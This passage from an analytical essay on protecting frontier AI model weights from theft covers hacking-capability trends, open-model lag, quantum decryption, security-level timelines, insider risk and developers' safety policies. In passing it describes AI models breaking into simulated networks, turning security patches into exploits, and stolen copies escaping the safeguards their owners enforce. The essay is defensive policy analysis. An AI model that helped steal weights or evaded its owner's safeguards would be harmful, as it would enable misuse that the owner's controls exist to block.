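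Data on software engineering offer some support for this view. METR measures the length of programming tasks that models can complete, in much the same way as AISI does for hacking. AISI calculates from METR's data that this length has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only to 4 months. Mythos Preview looked like a break in the cyber trend, but it was almost on trend by this broader measure.

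The better argument for acceleration is that AISI knew the trend and, after three years of testing, still expected Zero Energy to last longer. Two models released within about ten weeks of each other proved that forecast wrong. AISI says there is "currently no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow ...". This is a modest claim, since a slowdown might not show up in tests that models pass every time.

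This dispute matters less for estimating Z than it seems to. If the old trend is right and task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. AISI's slower 8-month estimate from 2025 would still mean nearly threefold growth a year, and no recent measurement supports going back to it. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that the agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned in June that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date "in months, not years". Haigh now advises organisations to review any risk analysis dating from 2025 or earlier. Estimates of Z need revising at least as often as those analyses.

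### Attack against defence

Defenders can use the same models. AISI reports that defenders have made significant advances in finding flaws with recent models, and the NCSC has published advice on using them this way. A defender has some advantages over an attacker. It can give the model its source code and network plans, and it doesn't need to hide. It can also repeat a $168 attack on its own network every week and fix whatever the model finds. AI developers are especially well placed because they have the most capable models months before anyone else and can run them without the safeguards that hinder outsiders.

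Organisations still have to repair flaws once they are found. The NCSC now wants them to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days, and many are far from managing that. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 88 per cent of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began with flaws in public-facing software, phishing, misuse of valid accounts or weaknesses in remote access. Organisations have known how to reduce these risks for years, but AI makes it easier for attackers to look for those that haven't done so.

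The evidence suggests that AI is helping attackers more than defenders for now, at least against ordinary organisations. Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some UK company networks on their own. It is less clear whether attackers also have the advantage against a leading AI developer, which can patch quickly and has the best tools. Nobody has shown a model getting past a capable security team or carrying weights through a restricted exit. But models can now find new software flaws for a few hundred dollars, so a defence that relies on having no exploitable flaws is becoming harder to trust. The long-lead measures, such as isolated networks and hardware limits, would be more reliable because they still offer some protection after an attacker has found a flaw.

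## How long does a stolen model stay valuable or dangerous?

A medical record has a shelf life, X, of 25 years or more because a patient's history stays sensitive whatever anyone else publishes. A model's value depends on what other models are available, and that changes every few months. X for weights also depends on who holds the copy. A business would want a product it did not pay to develop, a state would want a lead over its rivals, and a criminal would want help that the owner's safeguards block.

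### Commercial value

A stolen model loses most of its commercial value once anyone can download an equally good one. The research organisation Epoch AI measures this delay with an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Epoch AI's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so open models do not seem to be catching up.

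Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag on the day its weights come out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 4 November, matched Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind at its release in December.

These figures put the commercial X at two to six months, which is probably a little low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Both sources also measure the lag from a closed model's public release, but a thief may get the weights earlier. They can measure it only for closed models that an open model has already matched. On 3 December the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on Raschka's index against Kimi's 337, and nobody knows how long its lead will last.

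A free model can take customers before it is as good as the paid one. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the bank Revolut says it cut its coding costs by 90 per cent by moving 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. The owner also makes its own model obsolete by releasing better ones. By Raschka's dates, Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with a better version after 84 days.

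### A lead between states

A state that steals weights can run and adapt the model immediately, without doing its own research. If it only wants to use the model, the theft saves it however many months its own developers are behind. That may be only a few months for China, whose companies make the strongest open models. But public comparisons leave out unreleased models, so nobody outside government can measure this gap properly.

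Stealing a model would be worth more if the model could do AI research, because the benefit would then outlast the stolen weights. This is the case that most concerns Thiergart and colleagues. Using a model this way requires a lot of computing power, so a state without enough chips would gain little beyond the model itself.

Stolen weights also have intelligence value if a rival government relies on the model. Anyone with a copy can privately test as many inputs as they like to find ones that mislead the model. That advantage lasts as long as the model stays in service, which could be years if an agency is slow to approve and replace software. For a state, X could therefore range from a few months to several years, and the public lag figures give only the low end.

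### The danger of misuse

A stolen model is dangerous because its holder can use it to do harm that the owner would have blocked. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" and banned them. Anthropic could do that because Claude runs on systems it oversees, but it could not ban someone running a stolen copy.

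A stolen copy stops adding to the danger when equal capability is freely available, or when defences have adapted to it. The time open-weight models take to catch up with the frontier seems to measure the first condition, and the lag for hacking is of the same order as the lag for general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the hacking lag at 4 to 7 months and treats it as time for defenders to prepare. Barry's October analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a similar lag using a newer open model.

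| Source | What it compares | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | general benchmarks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| Epoch AI | general benchmarks | the best on each day, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months |
| Barry | hacking benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

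These lags do not settle how long the danger lasts, partly because they differ by task. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, on writing working exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser. It trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. The gap was much smaller when the task was breaking into simulated company networks. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian account of reporting by WIRED, describes tests by the evaluation company Vals. A restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent of the objectives at $17 to $46 an attempt, and an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent at $2 to $3.

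The average lag of open models understates how long an exceptional model stays ahead. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on hacking benchmarks. If open models keep trailing the trend by four to seven months, they would take 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

AISI itself points out that the hacking figures can't be extrapolated to biology or other dangerous fields either. Developers of open models might remove dangerous knowledge from them, or governments might stop the release of models that contain it. A stolen model could then remain the easiest source of that knowledge for years, even after free models had overtaken it at everything else.

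Once an open model matches the stolen one, the owner's X has ended in the sense that the theft no longer makes things worse. But everyone now has the capability, so the public is safer only if defences have adapted.

There is some evidence that defenders can use early access to a model to find more flaws. Anthropic gave 13 large American firms early access to Mythos Preview, and the number of flaws they disclosed more than doubled relative to Chinese firms that could not take part, according to a study summary that Mediafax reproduces. Relative to 26 large firms outside China, the increase was about 40 per cent. Anthropic chose the 13 firms, so they may have been unusually able to use the model. The figures also count disclosed flaws, which may not have been fixed.

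Fixing vulnerabilities takes longer, and the fixes can help attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. In the same month, a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures became known as "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, expects the rise in known vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off. He thinks the strain on emergency responders may be a sign that the system is working, which is fair, but the strain also suggests that a six-month lag gives defenders too little time. They would need even longer in biology, because vaccines and laboratory controls change more slowly than software.

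### Reading recorded weights after Q-Day

Attackers could also copy encrypted weights today and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. A one-terabyte model fits on about five dollars' worth of tape at the price given earlier, so storage costs would not stop them, and the model is worth far more to an attacker than most traffic.

Whether a quantum computer could decrypt a stolen copy depends on how the company protected the keys. For weights sent between data centres over an ordinary encrypted connection, the weak point is the key exchange, as it is for any recorded traffic. The company controls both ends of the link, so it can switch to a hybrid key exchange without waiting for customers or suppliers.

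Stored weights are usually safer because the company encrypts them with a symmetric key, and a quantum computer cannot usefully attack AES-256. The company normally encrypts that file key under a second key, which also resists quantum attack if it is symmetric. But if the second key is an RSA public key and the thief copied the encrypted file key along with the weights, Shor's algorithm would let the thief recover the file key and decrypt the weights. Companies should therefore check how they protect their file keys, especially for old backups and disks that staff carry between sites.

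If a CRQC arrives at the end of 2029, the early date some companies plan for, weights recorded today would be three years old. If it arrives in 2035, they would be nine. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4, the leading model of March 2023, scores about 126, while Kimi K2.6, which anyone could download in April 2026, scores about 152. Someone who had recorded GPT-4's weights at its release and decrypted them three years later would have had a much worse model than Kimi K2.6, which was free.

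Building an equivalent model from scratch also gets cheaper. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, the computing needed would fall to less than a twentieth in three years, so a state might find it easier in 2029 to train a model equivalent to today's best than to obtain a CRQC and decrypt a stolen copy.

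If weights stay commercially valuable for six months (X) and a CRQC arrives at the end of 2029, the exposure formula implies that a company could send weights without post-quantum protection until mid-2029 and none would be exposed during their commercial life. Relying on this would be unwise, since the danger of misuse could last longer and hybrid encryption adds little overhead. Still, the risk that someone records encrypted weights and decrypts them later is one of the weaker reasons for an AI company to hurry its post-quantum migration.

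Signatures are a better reason. Under the SL5 design, the chips that hold the weights run only code with an approved signature. If those chips still accept an old signature algorithm after Q-Day, an attacker who has reached the network could forge a signature for a program that copies the weights out. Equipment bought years earlier could then expose the company's newest model.

### User data and algorithmic insights

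Customers' data stays sensitive much longer than the weights of the model that processes it. People give AI systems their medical histories, legal problems and business plans, often over the public internet, where interception is easiest. Martin (2026) explains in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that officials take quantum computers seriously because some data collected today could still do damage a decade from now. Many customers' conversations could, but hardly any weights could, so AI infrastructure is highly exposed to harvesting mainly through its customers' data.

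It is harder to estimate how long algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, stay valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues judge this by how soon something better replaces an insight and how soon somebody else discovers it independently. They write that some insights give an advantage for only weeks, while others might remain uniquely valuable for years. Unlike weights, an insight can improve every later model its holder trains, provided the holder has enough chips, data and engineers. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it later trained.

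A model's weights reveal some of the techniques that produced them, so a thief could still profit from an obsolete model by studying how it was made.

Even so, a spy has little need to wait for Q-Day to learn a technique. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts and identified 44 ways to steal insights. The experts rated working through people and exploiting weaknesses in staff and procedures as highly feasible for all attackers, from amateurs to top-priority state operations. As with the poorly guarded databases in Shaw's model of migration costs, ordinary theft is likely to come long before quantum decryption.

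### Waiting for a better attacker

Some things an attacker can steal from an AI company today would become more useful as the attacker's tools improved. Stolen source code and firmware are the closest equivalent to recorded ciphertext. An attacker who can't find a flaw in a controller's firmware this year can keep the file and try again with each new model. The Firefox experiment suggests how cheap such searches may become, although the model in that experiment could use published fixes to see where to look, and a thief with only the source code could not.

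Unlike the sender of a recorded message, the owner can run the same search and fix what it finds. That ends the thief's advantage for software the owner can update, but not for firmware that nobody can change or for a design flaw in a chip.

Network maps and building plans also keep their value. A company may replace its best model every few months, but its data centres stay where they are, with the same doors, power supplies, cooling systems and outside connections. Plans copied in 2027 could help someone steal a model trained in 2032.

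Hidden access can also last for years. In February 2024 the US agencies CISA, the NSA and the FBI, with allied governments, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The victims included organisations in communications, energy, transport and water. The group used real accounts and administrative tools already present in the networks, which made it hard to distinguish from staff. It also renewed its access, and in one network it probably copied the password database from three servers over four years.

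The agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. The case shows how long a capable state can stay hidden, and that states do gain access well before they mean to use it. It is not evidence that anyone is doing this to AI companies, which probably watch their networks more closely than a small water utility can. Access is also easier to lose than recorded ciphertext, because a defender who finds the intruder can shut the accounts and rebuild the machines but cannot delete an enemy's archive.

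An intruder who stays hidden does not have to care how quickly models become obsolete. Someone who entered a developer's network in 2026 could ignore that year's weights and wait for a model that a state would try its hardest to steal. For such an attacker, X is how long the foothold, the unpatched controller or the building lasts, which may be five years or twenty. A company that asks only how long its current model will matter would get an answer in months and might conclude that slow, expensive protection is pointless, even though its next several models will depend on those longer-lived assets.

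## Does the deadline arithmetic hold for model weights?

Mosca wrote his inequality for data that an attacker can copy years before being able to read it. Most theft of weights doesn't work this way, because an attacker who can't break in today usually gets no encrypted copy to decrypt later. If a company will train its best model in 2029, an attacker can't copy those weights in 2027. Stealing weights is like forging a signature in this respect, so the main test is Y > Z, and Y − Z measures how long theft is possible.

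Shelf life determines how long the harm lasts. Suppose a capable attacker appears in year 1, the protection is ready in year 3 and a model stays useful for six months. The attacker can steal any model the company holds between years 1 and 3, and the last stolen copy stays useful until year 3.5. For the worst uses, shelf life may be far longer than six months. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo says that if a stolen model can help someone do something terrible, it hardly matters that its developer has a better one a few months later.

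The full test, X + Y > Z, still applies to anything an attacker collects early or the company builds to last. If a company keeps opening data centres without shielding for three more years and uses each for 15, the last one leaves service in year 18. It has to withstand every attacker who appears before then, and almost any estimate of Z is shorter than 18 years. Protecting new buildings is therefore urgent even for a company that doubts a state would think its present model worth stealing.

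Nobody seems to have published a version of Mosca's inequality for model weights, although an obscure one may exist. The closest work compares dates without using the formula. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) compares the timetable of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates the security of digital products, with what AI agents had already done. The act's first major duties took effect in September 2026, and the rest apply from December 2027. Agents had compromised consumer robots of a kind the act covers by March 2026, so in Mosca's terms Z came 21 months before the end of Y. The act also never treats AI as a tool an attacker might use.

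*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) comes closer to a calculation for weights. It supports *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and forecasts developers' security levels and AI's hacking ability. In the scenario, American developers reach SL3 in 2026, China steals the leading model in early 2027, and the victim needs about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5 with top-priority government effort. On these figures, Y exceeds Z by roughly a year.

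### Three cases for three levels

The sums below are illustrative, not a forecast, and measure time from the end of 2026. Z is the time until somebody can and wants to mount the kind of operation that a given level is meant to stop.

SL5 is the only level with published estimates of Y. The low case is one year, Dean's estimate for a company that has already finished SL3. Security professionals whom Dean's team polled at workshops leaned towards more than six months, even if the government treated the work as a top priority. The middle case is three years, based on Nevo's national programme, which would take two to three years to make SL5 available. Activating it might take another six months. The high case is five years, the figure in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* and in SecurityWeek's account of RAND's study, though both may come from the same source. *Implications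 of the AI security gap* puts companies at least several years away from even a reduced version of SL5, which fits the middle and high cases better than the low one.

The times needed to reach SL3 and SL4 are assumptions. Thiergart thought most leading developers were moving into SL3 some time after April 2025. Some may have finished, so the low case for SL3 is zero years. The middle case is one year, and the high case is two, about as long as Anthropic took to build a security team of a few dozen people. For SL4, each case is the midpoint between the SL3 and SL5 figures.

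The table gives Y − Z in years. Positive numbers are time during which theft is possible, and negative numbers are slack.

| Level and case | Y | Z = 0 | Z = 1 | Z = 2.5 | Z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL3, low | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.5 | −4 |
| SL3, middle | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| SL3, high | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
| SL4, low | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| SL4, middle | 2 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 |
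| SL4, high | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| SL5, low | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | −3 |
| SL5, middle | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 |
| SL5, high | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

Which column applies depends on the attacker. Z is zero for disgruntled employees and for states that could try to steal the weights tomorrow, because both already exist. A value of one year fits criminals who obtain an open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Astra during 2027. Thiergart and colleagues expect states to want the weights most when AI can do AI research, perhaps in 2028, which puts Z at one to two years for a top-priority operation. The last two columns, mid-2029 and the end of 2030, allow for slower progress or less interested attackers.

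The result is clearest for SL3, which is meant to stop insiders. Insiders are already present, so the first column applies, and a company that hasn't finished SL3 is late however AI develops. Developers can therefore justify that work without forecasting AI's hacking ability.

For SL5, the company is already late in eight of the 12 combinations and would have to start today to be on time in a ninth. It could safely wait only in the other three, and only if it knew it was in one of them. Two of those three use the low case, which depends on a government effort that the company can't order. The combinations are not equally likely, so the count isn't a probability, but it is hard to find reasonable beliefs under which putting off the slow work is safe.

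If a company delays by a year, every row where work remains gets worse. All the values of Y except zero rise by one, and the number of late combinations in the table goes from 17 to 23 out of 36.

The table does not support any particular deadline. The estimates of Y for SL5 differ by four years, as much as the values of Z do. A planner could get a better answer by timing a pilot building or asking a chip maker for a delivery date than by refining a forecast of attackers, but nobody has published a figure for either. The table also omits cost. A company that starts now and turns out to have had three years of slack will have paid for shielding before it needed it.

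### What changes in 30 months

Attackers would keep improving during Nevo's programme, which would take about 30 months at the midpoint of his range. The best models of spring 2026 could already finish a 12-hour task, the longest in AISI's set. The next table applies four published doubling times to that task length. Two come from AISI and two from Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm that tested models with the help of ten security professionals, as reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

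| Doubling time | Source | Growth in 30 months | The 12-hour task becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 months | Lyptus, since 2019 | 8 times | 100 hours |
| 8 months | AISI, November 2025 | 13 times | 160 hours |
| 5.7 months | Lyptus, since 2024 | 38 times | 460 hours |
| 4.7 months | AISI, February 2026 | 83 times | 1,000 hours |

At 40 hours a week, 160 hours is a month of an expert's work and 1,000 hours is about half a year's.

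Small errors in the doubling time produce large errors in these results. Growth over 30 months is 64-fold if the doubling time is 5.0 months and about 160-fold if it is 4.1 months, the two ends of AISI's range. The 4.7-month estimate also rests on roughly 15 months of results, but the calculation projects it 30 months ahead. AISI describes its fitted curve as an imperfect model, not a prediction or a fixed law. It adds that the evidence does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold, or how these skills will work against defended real-world systems.

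The table therefore can't supply Z, but it does affect what a company should build. If a security team starts work in January 2027 and designs against the hackers of that month, then by the time it finishes in mid-2029, attackers will have models that can work alone on tasks perhaps 13 or 83 times as long. That is a reason to choose measures that still work after an attacker has found a flaw, such as bandwidth limits, especially in a building that will be used for 15 years.

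### Where the comparison with cryptography fails

Once a quantum computer can recover a key, it can recover any key of that type, so the threat begins at a definite moment. Weight thieves improve gradually, and even a capable one may fail. RAND scored each method of attack by the chance that a single operation succeeds, and warned that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. If ten state operations a year targeted one developer and each had a 2 per cent chance of success, the yearly chance of a theft would be about 18 per cent. For weights, Z is therefore a risk that grows over time instead of a date, and planners can add up that risk year by year, as they can with uncertain forecasts of Q-Day.

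Cryptographers also have a standard replacement. A bank that has moved to ML-KEM can check that its connections use it and consider that part of the migration finished. The standard for SL5 is an early draft, and Thiergart and colleagues still list as an open question whether any long-distance network link can be made safe from a state. RAND expects attackers to invent new methods after a defender has dealt with the old ones. This weakens the arithmetic, because Mosca's rule treats the asset as safe after year Y. For weights, the risk only falls in year Y, and the company has to keep working to stop it from rising again.

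Weight security also lacks the kind of evidence that supports post-quantum cryptography. Cryptographers have proofs connecting the security of schemes such as ML-KEM to lattice problems, so years of failed attempts to solve those problems are evidence that the schemes are secure. For weight security, RAND gives the example of an otherwise comprehensive system with one forgotten, badly protected copy of the weights, and stresses that extra spending on defences against hackers doesn't make up for weak defences against burglars or spies. Finishing the security work on time is therefore necessary but not sufficient to protect the weights, which further weakens the deadline arithmetic.

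Weights do have an advantage here, because no single discovery would defeat guards, shielding, staff checks and a bandwidth limit together, whereas one mathematical discovery could break ML-KEM everywhere at once.

Cryptographic plans can concentrate on one kind of attack, but model weights can also be leaked by people or physically stolen. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of the time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Both apparently leaked through people who had been given access, without the use of AI for hacking.

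Dean assumes that about 0.5 per cent of staff at a leading American developer secretly work for a foreign power, a rate based on the number of spies in the Manhattan Project. If each person independently has that chance of being a spy, a group of 1,000 people with access to the weights almost certainly includes one. The chance falls to 63 per cent for a group of 200 and 14 per cent for a group of 30. This supports the experts who told RAND that access should be cut to the low tens of people.

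With these routes included, Z is the date when the earliest one opens, and Y is the date when the company closes the last one. A state that can bribe an engineer today already has an open route, so whether a company is late against it doesn't depend on how fast AI improves at hacking, the best-measured quantity in the calculation. That speed matters mainly for attackers who could not have tried without AI.

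The arithmetic may not work at all for algorithmic insights. Dean compares the two terabytes a thief would have to copy to steal a model's weights with the one kilobyte that could hold a month's best ideas. No bandwidth limit would stop a theft that small. If protection can never be finished, Y has no value to compare with Z.

### A target that becomes more valuable

An encrypted medical record is worth about the same to a thief each year until it expires, but each new model's weights are usually worth more than the last. This reverses one of the strongest arguments in post-quantum planning, that every month of delay permanently exposes another month of records. Delaying the protection of weights by a month does no harm if the company still finishes before a capable attacker arrives. The company should still start early because the work is slow, but it can't argue, as cryptographers do, that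 the damage has already begun, except in the case of plans, footholds and other things an attacker can collect in advance.

The owner of the weights also partly controls Z. A bank can't delay the quantum computer, but an AI company can postpone training a model worth a top-priority operation until its protection is ready. Its releases also help determine what attackers can do, since open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on hacking tasks within months. One company's restraint has less effect if its rivals go ahead, but this control over Z changes an input to the arithmetic and may be the most useful difference for a developer in a late row of the table.

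### Can AI shorten the defender's work?

Waiting could be better than starting now, but only if AI speeds up security work so much that a year's wait shortens the job by more than a year. For example, a company facing three years of work might wait one year, do everything in 18 months with better models, and finish six months earlier than if it had started immediately.

This is unlikely for the slow items. AI can already write and check software, but it does less to speed up pouring concrete, manufacturing a chip or interviewing an employee's referees. The longest remaining task sets the length of the preparation, so a company that is waiting three years for a chip would not be ready any sooner if it halved its software work.

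Faster software work may not keep software safe either. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue waiting for repair, each with a changing population of attackers, and measures risk by how many times a flaw is exploited before it is patched. In this model, that number can still grow without limit when AI speeds up attack and defence by the same proportion, because the bottleneck moves to another part of the defender's work.

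Suppose researchers find 80 flaws a month in a company's software, its engineers can write 100 fixes, and its testers can approve 150, so the company keeps up. If AI triples both the finding and the fixing, researchers find 240 flaws and engineers can write 300 fixes, but the testers still approve only 150, so the number of open flaws grows by 90 a month. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) likewise expects faster discovery to shift the difficulty from finding flaws to repairing and containing them.

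Nevo adds that attackers can use a new tool at once, while defenders usually have to evaluate it, get approval and install it across important systems. But he also cites a rise from 17 to 55 per cent in the share of companies using AI-powered security management between May 2023 and August 2024, which suggests that companies can quickly adopt what they can buy ready-made. Much of what SL5 requires can't be bought that way, so AI help changes Y, but probably by less than the optimists hope and mostly at the levels that are already easiest to reach.

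### Does state-proof security exist?

All the SL5 rows assume that the work can succeed. RAND's experts disagreed about whether it can, and two commentators on AI security described that disagreement online in terms that can be used in the deadline arithmetic.

One of them wanted "state-proof" security before AI speeds up AI research tenfold. When asked to define this, he said a Chinese operation that was among China's top three cyber priorities of the year should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights within two years, and that SL5 was roughly that standard. The other, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody could protect a file in daily use that well for that long against such an effort. He thought RAND had left out several standard espionage techniques. He also expected companies to refuse the isolation and supply-chain rules, adopt something much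 weaker and call it equivalent, as he had seen other organisations do. He read RAND's phrase about limiting "external connections to the completely isolated network" as an early sign of this, since a completely isolated network has no external connections.

The first commentator's standard is less demanding than it sounds. An 80 to 90 per cent chance of keeping the weights secure for two years means a 5 to 11 per cent chance of theft each year. At a constant rate, the chance of losing the weights at least once in five years is between 23 and 43 per cent. Dean's definition is looser still. A company reaches a given level if it has a 95 per cent chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights in under two months. Against a state that made such attempts back to back, with the same odds each time, the company would have only a 54 per cent chance of lasting two years. Few states could sustain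 that many top-priority operations against one target, but the example shows that a standard's strength depends heavily on the period it covers.

Past breaches give some support to the sceptic's view. RAND's own list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security includes the Iranian nuclear programme, Google, Microsoft and US intelligence agencies, whose protections SL5 imitates. Several national security experts told RAND that the great majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public, so the record of known breaches is an undercount. The same secrecy also hides failed operations, which would be evidence against the sceptic's view.

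But a hardware limit on output, which works because weights are so large, is a defence those organisations mostly lacked. The sceptic has a strong case that no defence is proof against a state, but a weaker one that defences make no useful difference. If a developer's yearly chance of losing its weights were 50 per cent with ordinary security and 10 per cent with an imperfect SL5, the chance over three years would fall from 88 to 27 per cent. Both yearly figures are invented, and nobody has published better ones.

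His prediction that companies won't adopt the measures is harder to answer. The SL5 Task Force designed its enclaves partly to make the rules bearable, and the sceptic could call that the start of the watering-down he described. The prediction will be tested by whether a company accepts the most burdensome measures, the limits on training and on daily access to the weights.

If the sceptic is right about SL5, Y is infinite for that level and the company is late whatever Z is. The SL3 and SL4 rows still hold, because criminals, insiders and routine state operations are easier to stop. The sceptic leaned towards spending more on limiting the damage after a theft, but doubted that companies would, because they would have to admit that their defences will probably fail. RAND called such planning important but left it out of its study. This work also takes time, because software owners have to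 repair what the stolen model could attack and health authorities have to prepare for what it could help someone make. It has to be finished by the day of the theft, and its Y depends on many organisations that have never held the weights.

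## Should weight security follow a date or a capability trigger?

Post-quantum rules mostly set a deadline by year. A US agency has to move its priority systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030, however quantum computers develop before then. AI developers mostly use capability triggers, which require stronger protection once a model or an attacker reaches a stated capability. A date is easy to plan around and to check, but it is only as reliable as the estimate of Z used to set it. A trigger adjusts to the pace of progress, but it may go off too late for the company to finish the work.

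### What the developers have promised

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the original principle as "if-then", meaning that if a model passed a certain capability level, the company should add stricter safeguards, including against theft of the weights. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safety and security measures.

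The February 2026 rewrite ended that unconditional promise. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own, because if careful developers stopped, the least careful would determine how fast AI develops.

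Anthropic's recommendations for the industry and its own plan differ most for models that automate AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. For such models, Anthropic recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4, the level meant to stop routine operations by leading cyber powers. In its own plan, Anthropic promises research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers and close monitoring of internal AI development, but no security level.

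For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises at least its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is weaker than RAND's SL3 against insiders. RAND designed SL3 largely to stop them, while in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state, from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to gain dangerous access through a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That reasoning is fair for amateurs seeking weapons, but it doesn't apply to a state that wants the model for itself.

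Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are worse. Neither applies in a close race where some competitors lack strong protections, though Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances too.

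The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic now promises a good argument for safety but decides for itself what counts as one. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than retaining promises that nobody will follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. Both points seem right. The old promise was stricter, though it was worth little if Anthropic would have dropped it under pressure.

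The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The framework doesn't define its security standard by how capable an attacker the developer must withstand. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework does, matching capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, from SL2 for help with mass-casualty attacks to higher levels for automated AI research. Developers often revise these policies, so both companies may have changed their terms since. Anthropic has amended its policy four times since rewriting it in February.

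In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, as updated in October 2026, Anthropic also sets dates, aiming to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It describes these targets as public goals, not hard commitments, and has withheld parts of the roadmap to avoid helping attackers. On the same page, it says AI could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so Anthropic may finish these improvements some months after the models that most need them arrive.

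### What the law requires

Signatories of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) must specify which attackers their security should stop, including at least insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. They may phase in protections as their models become more capable, so this rule is a capability trigger too. The duty does not cover a model less capable than one anyone can download, so it ends at about the point where a stolen copy loses its commercial value. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most powerful general-purpose models.

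California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that includes how they protect unreleased weights from insiders and outsiders. The law does not say how strong the protection must be, so a company could comply by publishing a modest plan and keeping to it. New York also requires a published framework, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the state's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

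California treats a theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. A June proposal for legislation from Anthropic (2026) would count any unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights. Planners can't estimate how often thefts happen if companies don't have to report them.

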